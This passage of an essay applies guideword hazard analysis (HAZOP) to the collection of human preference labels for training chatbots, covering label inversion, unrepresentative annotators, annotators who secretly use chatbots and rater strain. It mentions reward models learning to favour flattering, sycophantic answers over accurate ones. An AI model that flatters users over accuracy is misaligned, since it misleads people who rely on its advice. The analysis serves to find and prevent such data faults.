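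Qi and colleagues introduced five guidewords, including "wrong", "incapable" and "perturbed", because they expected the traditional ones to miss some faults in machine learning. "Perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered, is a useful addition because the standard guidewords don't cover malice. "Wrong" seems less useful than the standard guidewords, because the team already knows that a label can be wrong, whereas REVERSE or AS WELL AS would prompt it to ask how. For example, an annotator might confuse the dock with its reflection, or include a nearby rope in the dock's outline.

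HILLS is also meant to trace faults from one level to another. If "no action" appears at the top level and "no localisation" in the middle, the shared guideword suggests that the robot may stop because it has lost track of its position. Qi and colleagues admit that this works only when teams happen to choose the same words, and that the choice is rather subjective. They sketch a network of probabilities as an alternative, but its values are illustrative. They didn't compare HILLS with another method or check the hazards it identified against failures of the robot.

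In the *Journal of System Safety*'s issue *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023), Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert, four engineers whose work the US Army funded, look for a way to make machine learning acceptable in aircraft. Ordinary flight software follows detailed written requirements that an inspector can trace into the code. This isn't possible with a trained model, because its behaviour comes from its data, so they propose analysing the data instead. Their main contribution is the timing, since they would do this analysis before anyone collects the data.

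Their data hazard assessment is an FMEA in which the components are features of the data and their sources. For each one, the analyst asks what the model would do if that feature were missing or faulty, and what the aircraft would do as a result. The developer uses the answers to decide which data to collect first. Once the dataset exists, the developer checks it against the analysis and fills the gaps, for instance with synthetic data. Any remaining gap must be reported to the certification authority.

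Carter and colleagues didn't carry out such an analysis themselves. They used a page of the vision list as their example and counted 1,469 entries in the list. This suggests a sensible way to divide the work, in which a guideword study can find faults that nobody had recorded and an FMEA can then trace each one to its effect. They also put the analysis before data collection, an order that would suit a preference pipeline too.

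### When the data are judgements

All of these engineers can check their data against something outside the data. The distance to a wall doesn't depend on who measures it, and an underwater picture either contains a dock or doesn't. But a preference label records a choice, and it can do so without error even when that choice is a poor guide to anything else.

An annotator comparing responses to the tenant who asked about withholding rent might pick response B because it takes the tenant's side, and the software would store "B". In the SCSC's terms, that label is unaltered, complete and traceable to the annotator. Its fidelity is harder to judge because it depends on what the label is supposed to represent. The label is faithful if it is meant to record the annotator's taste, but badly wrong if it is meant to identify the answer that would serve the tenant best. Someone studying a camera seldom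 has to think about this, but a team studying a preference pipeline has to decide it when writing down the design intent, or it won't be able to say which labels deviate.

Disagreement is also ambiguous. Two annotators who choose different answers may both be right, because one values brevity and the other wants every exception spelled out, whereas if two instruments give different distances to the same wall, at least one of them is wrong. Some of the disagreement among InstructGPT's annotators was presumably due to error, but we can't tell how much from the agreement rate. Nor does a high agreement rate show that the labels they agreed on are correct, since annotators can share a bias.

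The vision experiment is difficult to repeat with preferences, which have no equivalent of the true distances that Zendel and colleagues had for much of each image and used to show that their hazards mattered. Fresh labels from other annotators are the obvious substitute, but they can't reveal a bias that both groups share. If both groups like flattery, a reward model that has learned to favour flattery will look accurate on the comparisons where the hazard is present. KITTI has a milder form of the same problem, because reflections mislead both the camera and the laser.

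The experiment could still work where a response makes a checkable claim. A housing lawyer can establish whether a tenant who withholds rent risks eviction, but would be little help in judging how blunt the answer should be. A team could then measure how often the reward model scores the legally wrong answer higher, and compare cases where that answer flatters the tenant with cases where neither answer does.

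## Applying guidewords to a preference pipeline

Searches up to December 2026 found no published guideword study of human feedback, so the study below is a hypothetical example. Its figures are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

Several published analyses come close to applying guidewords to a preference pipeline. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) covers advanced AI, but it uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in the interactions between people, organisations and machines that doesn't use guidewords. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) also uses STPA, and the hazards it lists for a medical training set include wrong labels, unbalanced categories and too few examples. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) analyses how RLHF and other safety techniques can fail, but not the steps that produce the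 labels. The underwater-robot study by Qi and colleagues is still the closest. SCSC (2024) excluded most known hazards of large language models from its data guidance because it judged that they arise in society, the whole system or the algorithm, though it accepted that biased data could be a problem.

### Eight nodes

Suppose a developer is about to pay for a new round of comparisons for a chatbot that answers everyday questions, including the tenant's question about withholding rent. In its 2016 guidance, SCSC advised that the people who use data should help assess its risks alongside the people who produce it, because the danger depends on the use. The team therefore includes someone who trains reward models, an experienced annotator, the engineer who built the annotation interface, a leader and a recorder. They divide the pipeline into eight nodes.

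| Node | Design intent | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt selection | Choose prompts that reflect what users will ask, including risky requests | Source; range of topics; number per topic |
| Response sampling | Offer responses that differ in ways that matter, from a model close to the one in training | Number of responses; difference in quality; model that wrote them |
| Recruiting and instructing annotators | Find people who can make the judgement and tell them what it should rest on | Number of annotators; expertise; content of the instructions |
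| The judgement | Record the right choice (three versions of "right" follow) | Grounds of the judgement; time spent; recorded choice |
| Quality filtering | Remove careless or mistaken labels and keep the rest | Share of labels rejected; grounds for rejection |
| Combining labels | Turn several people's labels into one signal and keep what training needs | Weight of each annotator; detail kept |
| Hand-off to training | Deliver each label with its own prompt and responses while it still applies | Age of the labels; matching of labels to responses |
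| Feedback from deployed users | Add reactions that show how well answers served the people who asked | Who responds; timing; weight against paid labels |

According to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), every such pipeline requires decisions about how to select annotators, instruct them, validate their labels and aggregate the results. The table covers these in the recruiting, filtering and combining nodes. Some of its parameters come from problems developers have already had. For example, *Llama 2* (2023) reports that as Meta's chatbot improved between rounds of data collection, the kinds of response it produced shifted, so older labels described an outdated version of the model. The hand-off node therefore includes the age of the labels. The "detail kept" parameter is based on a problem with UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset with scores from an AI model.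 According to *Helpful or Safe?*, its raw labels score four qualities separately, but a popular version reduces them to one verdict per prompt, even when helpfulness and safety conflict.

The STPA analysis of frontier AI argues against dividing a complex system into parts, because some failures come only from the way the parts interact. A preference pipeline can fail this way. Suppose the developer recruits people who mostly agree with its own staff, and the filter then removes anyone who often disagrees with the majority. Either rule might be defensible alone, but together they leave almost no dissent in the data. A team that examines one node at a time could miss this, so the leader should ask at each node how earlier steps have affected the people and labels that reach it.

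### What the judgement should record

Developers could probably agree on most of the intents in the table. The intent of the judgement is harder to agree on, because there are at least three reasonable accounts of what a preference label should record. These accounts differ in how they treat the annotator who picks response B because it takes the tenant's side, even though it leaves out the risk of eviction.

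| Intent | What the label should record | Is the label for response B a deviation? |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | The response the annotator likes | No |
| Informed choice | The response the annotator would choose if well informed | Yes |
| Written standard | The response that better meets a set of written rules | Yes |

A team could apply all eleven guidewords to this judgement under the taste intent and find no deviation. The label does deviate under informed choice, because someone who knew that tenants can lose their homes this way would presumably have chosen A. It also deviates under a written standard that puts accuracy above tone.

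Qi and colleagues observe that a guideword study assumes problems arise only from deviations, so a team can't use one to find a fault that its stated intent permits. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) searched a public Anthropic dataset for labels that favoured sycophancy. In the most suspect cases, the chosen responses included excessive apologies and a personal tone, while the rejected ones were more neutral and factual. If the dataset was meant to record taste, those labels may all be correct, in which case a guideword study would not flag them.

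The other two intents also have gaps. Someone who knows the law may still enjoy hearing that they have asked a sensible question, so informed choice can be used to detect flattery only when better information would change the choice. Informed choice also can't be observed directly, but a developer can approximate it by telling a sample of annotators about the risk of eviction and asking them to choose again. A written standard is easier to check, but if its rules omit flattery or tell the model to be supportive, the label for B may comply with them.

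Coyne's paper isn't about hazard analysis, but it gives reasons for choosing between these intents. It distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the "extension" role, annotators stand in for the developer's own staff, who may overrule them. This role fits a written standard. In the "evidence" role, annotators help to establish something independent of the developer, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Informed choice fits this role when the question is factual. In the "authority" role, a representative group has some right to decide how the system behaves, whether or not its members can show that they are correct. Taste is the closest match for this role. The correspondence is loose. For example, DeepMind's rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", are a written standard, but Coyne counts their use as evidence because annotators seem to be detecting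 an objective violation.

The choice of intent also affects what counts as a deviation at other nodes. According to Coyne, OpenAI set a soft threshold for InstructGPT that screened out annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That makes sense if annotators stand in for the researchers. Anthropic, in research from the same year, mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves and did not filter them by agreement. OpenAI's threshold would have been a fault in Anthropic's pipeline because it would have removed the independent opinions the pipeline was meant to collect.

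Developers who don't state which role they intend annotators to play may get a mixture of roles. OpenAI's instructions asked annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that annotators could take this to mean by the standards of company policy, their own values or those of the community. He suggests such wording may partly explain why annotators often disagree. He recommends separating the qualities of a response and choosing an annotator role for each. In the tenant example, a housing lawyer could check the legal claims against a written standard, while ordinary users decided how blunt the answer should be.

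A team can also guard against a badly chosen intent by measuring deviations from what users expect. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, redefine most of the guidewords this way. In a first workshop, five participants applied them to an assistive robot and identified hazards missing from the usual lists, such as erosion of the user's confidence. The participants believed they would not have found some of the hazards without the method, but there was no comparison group. The tenant expects sound legal advice, so this version would expose the problem with response B even if the developer had chosen the taste intent. It would work less well for users who expect to be flattered.

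The illustration uses informed choice from here on, because it suits a chatbot that gives advice and doesn't need a rule for every question.

### The guidewords for judgements

Qi and colleagues redefined LESS and MORE for machine learning as a smaller or larger amount of data. These definitions work for a count of labels, but a developer can have the right number of labels and still have poor judgements, so the following meanings apply to the judgement itself.

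| Guideword | Meaning for a judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | The annotator makes no real judgement | Clicks the left-hand response without reading either |
| MORE | A relevant quality counts for too much | Lets extra detail outweigh a legal error |
| LESS | The judgement gets too little time, care or knowledge | Spends 20 seconds on two long answers about rent law |
| AS WELL AS | An improper consideration joins the proper ones | Checks the law but also favours the response that takes the tenant's side |
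| PART OF | The annotator judges only some of what matters | Judges the tone and skips the legal claims |
| REVERSE | The choice or its record is the opposite of the right one | Misreads the question and marks the worse response |
| OTHER THAN | The annotator answers a different question | Picks the response they would enjoy hearing |
| EARLY | The judgement comes too soon to reflect the outcome | The tenant clicks thumbs-up weeks before the landlord reacts |
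| LATE | The judgement comes when it no longer applies | Compares responses from a model that the developer has replaced |
| BEFORE | The choice comes too soon in the sequence | Decides after reading response A, then skims B |
| AFTER | A step comes too late in the sequence | Reads the rule on legal accuracy after finishing the batch |

Flattery can appear under AS WELL AS or OTHER THAN, and the remedy depends on which. Under AS WELL AS, an annotator who checked the law but was also swayed by a sympathetic tone might do better if the interface asked for separate ratings of accuracy and tone. Under OTHER THAN, the annotator thought the task was to pick the more pleasant response and needs clearer instructions.

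None of the eleven guidewords directly covers whose judgement the labels represent, but the SCSC's 2016 edition lists ordinary words under each property of data, including "representative", "typical" and "unbiased" under fidelity. A leader could use these words in a second pass and ask, for instance, whether the annotators are representative of people who rent their homes.

Annotators could take part in such a discussion with little preparation. Watson's *HCI HAZOP* describes a version of the method with guideword descriptions rewritten around harm to people. This version showed promise in pilot workshops, even with participants who had no training in it.

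### REVERSE on the recorded choice

Some faults in this node have nothing to do with what the annotator thinks. The team's record for an inverted label might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | The judgement |
| Design intent | Record the response that the annotator would choose if well informed |
| Guideword and parameter | REVERSE + recorded choice |
| Deviation | The database stores the response that the annotator rejected |
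| Cause | The interface swaps the responses on screen, but the software that saves the click doesn't take account of the swap |
| Consequences | (1) The reward model learns the wrong preference; (2) the policy moves towards responses that annotators rejected; (3) the developer dismisses careful annotators whose labels look careless |
| Safeguards | (1) The developer monitors agreement between annotators; (2) it tests the reward model on labels held back from training |
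| Recommendations | (1) Save the identity of the chosen response instead of its position; (2) add test pairs with known answers |

Interfaces often swap the positions of the two responses so that a habit of clicking on the left doesn't favour one model. The interface in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), for example, showed two answers in random left-right order, and 100 annotators used it to make 80,000 judgements. The software then has to record which response was on which side. If it always treats the left-hand response as A, it inverts the label whenever A was on the right, which is about half the time. If it records the swaps but reads the record backwards, it inverts every label. A bug that affects only the mobile version inverts only labels from phones.

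The damage depends on the share of inverted labels. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators choose response A, which would make A's score about 1 higher than B's under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the software inverts 10% of the labels at random, the expected share for A falls to 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 68.4%, and the gap shrinks to about 0.77. The gap disappears if the software inverts 50% of the labels, and B's score is about 1 higher than A's if it inverts all of them.

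Neither safeguard in the record would detect a complete inversion. Two annotators who both chose A would both appear to have chosen B, so their rate of agreement would not change. The reward model would also do well on the held-out labels, because the software would have inverted those too. Agreement and accuracy would both fall if the software inverted half the labels, so the safeguards are more likely to detect a bug that makes the labels useless than one that makes them systematically wrong.

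Test pairs with known answers can catch both. The developer mixes in pairs where one response is plainly better, such as a sensible answer beside an answer to some other question, and sends them through the same software as the rest. Suppose attentive annotators choose the better response 95% of the time. If the software inverts a share s of the labels, the expected share of correct labels in the database is:

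0.95 × (1 − s) + 0.05 × s = 0.95 − 0.9s

The score would be 86% with a tenth of the labels inverted, 50% with half and 5% with all of them. A score far below 50% points strongly to inversion, because careless clicking would push the score towards 50% and no lower. But a score of 86% is ambiguous, because it would also result if the software worked perfectly and a fifth of the labels came from people clicking at random (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%).

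The team can tell these explanations apart by splitting the results by the position of the better response. If the software always treats the left-hand response as A, and A is the better one, the score will be about 95% when A is on the left and 5% when it is on the right. Random clicking would lower both scores equally. An engineer can also rule out human error by clicking a known response in each layout and checking what the database stores.

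The test pairs have to be easy. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) found that annotators matched domain experts only about 70% of the time. If the test used pairs that hard, inverting a tenth of the labels would lower the expected score only from 70% to 66%, which a team could mistake for normal weekly variation. Easy pairs also avoid the argument about intent, since taste, informed choice and any sensible written standard should all favour the same response.

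Similar mechanical faults are on record. A note on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, describes hundreds of UltraFeedback examples in which a response had a highly negative written critique but the top score of 10. The people who found them had sorted the data by score and read some of the highest-rated responses. Asking annotators for a short reason with each choice might likewise make inverted human labels easier to spot. In *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), researchers repeating a machine translation study found that a script let later annotations overwrite earlier ones. That fault belongs under PART OF, because some of the judgements never reached the final statistics.

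### How long the study would take

The node table gives two or three parameters for each node, but a full study might need five. For the judgement, the team could add the order of reading and the annotator's confidence. The number of prompts for discussion would then be:

8 nodes × 5 parameters × 11 guidewords = 440

Many of these would be meaningless, such as REVERSE applied to the number of annotators. If 150 remain (about the same proportion as in Crawley's drilling-rig matrix) and each takes 10 minutes, the study needs 25 hours, or 13 sessions under Haugen and Rausand's two-hour limit. A team of six would spend 150 working hours in meetings, plus the time to prepare and write up the results.

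Ten minutes is probably enough to discuss an inverted label, which an engineer can confirm by reading the code, but it seems too short for a question such as what a well-informed annotator would have chosen. If 30 of the 150 discussions took half an hour each, the total would rise to 35 hours. Adding a sixth parameter to every node would create another 88 prompts, or about 5 more hours at the original rate.

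*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of a "combinatorial explosion" when analysts consider too many deviations or go into too much detail. Menon and Rainer's workshop ran out of time before it covered every combination. A preference team with only a day should therefore start with the judgement, where an unnoticed fault can pass through every later check, instead of working from the first node until time runs out. Language models might eventually reduce the work. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a carefully prompted model could support the early stages of a study, using a portable water production system as their example.

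### Grading known faults

One way to judge the method is to ask whether the guidewords would have led a team to faults that researchers have already documented, and this requires a scale.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted directly | A guideword and a parameter describe the fault almost by themselves | REVERSE + recorded choice suggests an inverted label |
| Prompted only with knowledge | The combination points towards the fault, but the team must already know something to recognise it | MORE + share of labels rejected suggests over-filtering, but not its effect on judgements of harm |
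| Not prompted | No combination leads to the fault, or the stated intent permits it | A flattering response wins under the taste intent |

The middle example comes from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent annotators tended to rate content as less harmful, so removing them raised the average harm rating. Any team could ask whether the filter removes too many labels, but someone would need to know or suspect that more consistent annotators give harsher ratings to see that the filter might also change which responses count as harmful.

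A fault's grade can depend on the intent chosen for the analysis. Flattery is graded "not prompted" when the intent is taste. When the intent is informed choice, applying AS WELL AS to "grounds of the judgement" leads directly to flattery, at least where better information would have changed the choice.

These grades probably overstate how well the method works, because the person assigning them already knows the answer. OTHER THAN can describe almost any fault once it is known. Someone who has just read about inconsistent annotators could write "the filter removes labels other than the bad ones" and call the fault directly prompted. A stricter rule is to use only parameters that were in the node table before the assessor learned of the fault, and to give the top grade only when the deviation would make sense to someone who had never heard of the case. Even this rule doesn't remove the bias,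 since the age of the labels is in the table because of what happened with Llama 2. A fairer test would use a team that had not read about any of these faults.

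## Hazards in collecting feedback

Many known faults in preference data arise before an annotator compares any responses. The prompts may cover too few subjects, the annotators may come from too narrow a group, the responses may be too similar, or the working conditions may prevent careful judgement. The table pairs each fault with the closest guideword and parameter. The grades follow the stricter rule, which allows only parameters that were already in the node table.

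| Fault | Node | Guideword + parameter | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts cover only some uses | Prompt selection | PART OF + range of topics | Prompted directly |
| Annotators represent only some people | Recruiting and instructing | PART OF + expertise | Prompted only with knowledge |
| Responses share one outlook | Response sampling | LESS + difference in quality | Prompted only with knowledge |
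| An outdated model wrote the responses | Response sampling | OTHER THAN + model that wrote them | Prompted directly |
| A chatbot does the judging | The judgement | OTHER THAN + grounds of the judgement | Prompted only with knowledge |
| Annotators have too little time | The judgement | LESS + time spent | Prompted directly |
| Annotators don't know what counts as good work | Recruiting and instructing | LESS + content of the instructions | Prompted directly |
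| Annotators are tired | The judgement | LATE + time spent | Prompted only with knowledge |
| Annotators see too much distressing material | Prompt selection | MORE + number per topic | Prompted only with knowledge |
| Shared strain shifts many annotators the same way (a hypothesis) | None | None | Not prompted |
| Only some users give feedback | Feedback from deployed users | PART OF + who responds | Prompted directly |
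| Users click before they know the outcome | Feedback from deployed users | EARLY + timing | Prompted directly |

### Missing questions

If none of the prompts concern housing, the reward model has to score answers to the tenant's question using what it learned from comparisons on other topics, such as recipes or code. The usual safeguard is to take prompts from real users. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors working on real ChatGPT conversations. They read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several responses.

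OpenAI first runs the conversations through a model that removes personal details, and acknowledges that this model sometimes removes too much or too little. Removing too much is another case of PART OF. If the model deleted the tenant's city, for example, an annotator might not be able to check which rent law applies.

Who writes the prompts also affects their topics. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models about subjects they chose and rate the responses. The team then tested whether traits such as age, gender and religion predicted which of 22 topics a person raised. About 11% of the links tested were statistically significant, compared with the about 1% expected by chance. For instance, women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from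 any other region.

The instructions also affected which topics people chose. People tended to bring up abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict when the researchers asked for something controversial, but leaned towards recipes, travel and popular culture when the choice was left open. A developer that collects only everyday requests will therefore get few comparisons on the questions that divide people most.

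### Missing people

According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the annotators in Anthropic's early research all lived in the United States. About 68% were White, roughly 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university degree. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare the dataset from that research with PRISM and with Community Alignment, a larger dataset they collected at Meta.

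| | Anthropic's early dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Average per annotator | About 1,470 | 18 | 65 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with a sample balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | UK, US | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |

The average annotator in Anthropic's set supplied about 1,470 comparisons, so one person's habits could strongly influence the data. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to draw on a wider range of people. They recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay study participants, and their participants were born in 75 countries. They matched the British and American samples to census figures and ran 33 smaller national studies to balance the other regions. The sample still leans towards White, Western and educated people. All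 the participants spoke English, and 94% of those from the Middle East came from Israel.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether the choice of annotators matters by repeatedly drawing panels of 10 to 100 people, letting each panel pick its favourite model, and checking how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less. In the United States, panels of 100 men chose worse for the population than mixed panels of the same size. All-White panels appeared to choose better than mixed panels for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't White, a loss not visible in the average. The panels chose between finished models, and the researchers didn't train a new one on their ratings, so the size of the effect on a reward model is unknown.

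A guideword team could easily overlook this fault. The node table lists the number of annotators and their expertise but nothing about their backgrounds. Applying PART OF to expertise might lead the team to notice that nobody in the pool knows rent law, but they would consider age, religion or nationality only if someone knew that these affect people's choices. The usual safeguard is to recruit to quotas, which can only balance the traits that somebody thought to list.

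### Responses that hardly differ

If both responses tell a tenant to stop paying rent and neither warns about eviction, the annotator's choice between them can't train the reward model to value that warning.

Zhang and colleagues found that this happens with values as well as facts. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. For example, one response might comfort a grieving user with religious faith and another with secular advice. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts. People's choices varied widely within every country, but in English nearly all the models gave secular answers that stressed individual freedom. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four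 answers to one prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help.

The team then tried to train models towards particular values using PRISM's prompts. An AI judge chose the response in each pair that better fitted the target values, which kept the labelling method constant while the researchers varied the responses. With ordinary responses, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance. When the team instructed a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the win rates rose to around 70–90%. The same AI judge supplied the labels and scored the results, which is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the responses but does not show how people would have rated the trained models.

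Telling the model to be diverse is an easy safeguard, and Zhang and colleagues used it to collect Community Alignment. However, Lambert advises collecting labels on responses like those the policy would write, and a model told to be diverse may write things the policy never would. The remedy for LESS can therefore introduce OTHER THAN. Zhang's team limited this risk by including one ordinary response in each opening set of four.

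Applying the guide word LESS to "difference in quality" would lead a team to consider pairs in which both responses are equally good. The team would ask about values only if it knew that models from different companies share an outlook.

Responses can also come from an older model than the one in training. If the old model often got rent law wrong and the new one gets it right but flatters the tenant, the old comparisons will mostly teach the reward model to spot errors that no longer occur. Public datasets go out of date quickly. Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in November and December 2023 using the top-ranked models of the time, and developers released Gemini, Claude 3 and Llama 3 before the paper was published. The usual safeguard is to collect new comparisons whenever the policy changes substantially. An analyst can find this fault directly by applying the guide word OTHER THAN to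 "model that wrote the responses".

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), also from 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Nobody gave a count, though one contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. The report therefore establishes that the practice exists but not how common it is.

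When an annotator uses a chatbot to choose between responses, the label records the chatbot's preference but enters the database as a person's. This can also raise agreement between annotators, which a developer that monitors agreement would take as a sign that the labels had improved. Suppose people choose response A 70% of the time, independently of one another, so that two annotators agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If 30% of the annotators start using a chatbot that always picks A, the overall share for A rises to 79% and agreement rises to 67%.

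Measured rates of AI use vary greatly, and they come from other kinds of paid online work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) tested Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who summarised medical abstracts, and *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) gave a similar task to 168 people on Prolific. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) used a survey about drones and flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who admitted to using AI.

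| When | Platform | Task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarising abstracts | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summarising abstracts | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Five-minute survey | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Ten-minute survey | 2% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Five-minute survey | 83.7% |

The 2025 samples had only about 50 people each, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm that the people they flagged had used AI. The figures for Prolific in 2025 may be lower because of the task, since people are more tempted to paste a long abstract than a question about their own opinion. The Mechanical Turk figure may be partly due to organised accounts, because 41% of those participants had closely related internet addresses. Participants on both platforms had approval ratings above 98%, so a good rating by itself offers little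 protection.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by Prolific that found little chatbot use among highly rated participants. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to join the study, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detection tool.

It is hard to say which of these rates is closest to that of preference annotators. Comparing two long responses involves tedious reading, as summarising does, but the companies that hire annotators also watch for AI use and dismiss people for it. One document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion.

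Speed may be a poor clue that an annotator used AI. The people whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes over the survey, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Wording is a clue only if the annotator writes something instead of just choosing A or B, which is another reason to ask for a short explanation with each choice.

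Making AI harder to use doesn't guarantee better judgements. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, AI use fell to an estimated 27.5% or somewhat more, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

A developer that openly uses an AI judge knows which labels came from the model, so it can measure the model's errors, which it can't do for a chatbot it doesn't know about. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, checked their judge against 120 comparisons they had labelled by hand. It was right 86% of the time on one pair of opposing values and 78% on the other.

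A team that applies the guide word OTHER THAN to the grounds of the judgement would probably think first of an annotator who picks the response they would enjoy hearing. The team would think of an annotator who relies on a chatbot for the judgement only if it knew that annotators use chatbots, but most teams in late 2026 would know this. Some annotators deliberately choose the worse response, and one told Cox that the aim was to sabotage the models.

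### Time, instructions and strain

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, conducted between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. The two groups recruited through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The respondents included search raters and content moderators as well as people who judge chatbots, and nobody checked the quality of their labels.

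About 69% of respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. The worker also said that on some projects a task expired after an hour and anyone who hadn't finished went unpaid. An annotator under this pressure has good reason to skim, or to paste both responses into a chatbot.

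Many respondents also didn't know what their employers wanted. Only 14% found the measures of their performance completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. Some 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. An annotator in this position may guess which answer a reviewer would approve of instead of judging which one would serve the tenant.

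Sometimes the instructions themselves call for a partial judgement (PART OF). AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to assess, and began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

A team could identify the shortage of time and the unclear instructions directly by applying LESS. Fatigue and distress are harder to identify. With MORE + number per topic, the team might consider whether a dataset contains too many prompts about suicide, but it would still have to consider the effect on the person who reads them all day. Workers in the survey described watching videos of people dying and of cruelty to animals. About 62% said that their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent on sensitive material.

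Employers' usual safeguards are timers, quality-control tasks and automatic suspension, and 31% of respondents had experienced a suspension. These measures can identify people who are slow or often wrong, but do little about the conditions that made them slow or inaccurate. One worker for the vendor Telus said his employer tested him every week but trained him only for ordinary tasks. A preference team could instead base time limits on response length, limit shifts on distressing prompts, and record the time of each judgement so that it can check whether choices change late in a shift.

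### A hypothesis about shared strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain might push many annotators' judgments in the same direction, so their errors would not cancel out in a large dataset as tired annotators' random mistakes mostly do. By "rater state" they mean a person's mood, attention and emotional control while working. They suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort, approve of the user unconditionally and put off practical advice. The strain could come from the prompts themselves, or from earlier shifts spent labelling harmful content for the same vendor.

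Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from people under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by δ. The share of all labels for that response then rises by:

f × δ = 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

These values are illustrative. If annotators would otherwise have split evenly, the comforting response now wins 53% of the time, and its score under the Bradley-Terry formula is about 0.12 higher than its rival's. At the theoretical optimum with a weak penalty (β = 0.1), this small advantage would multiply the comforting response's odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

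Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for clustered data, in which n is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their answers:

effective sample = total annotators / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a within-group correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is about 48 people. The average shift stays the same, but its estimate becomes much less precise.

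Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an effect and a plan to audit for it, but nobody has yet shown that the effect exists. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of it in preference annotators, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation. The most direct of their five predictions is that annotators' preference for unconditional approval should grow as they see more distressing material, though only developers and their vendors have the records to test this. Outsiders can test whether a public model is especially comforting when a prompt involves distress or loneliness, but a company might have trained the model to behave that way on purpose. Evidence that annotators' choices stayed stable over time, after adjusting for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

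A guideword study would probably miss this fault, if it is real, because the team considers one judgement at a time. The team might well discuss a tired annotator, but the node table has no parameter for what the annotators have in common.

### Who clicks, and what a click means

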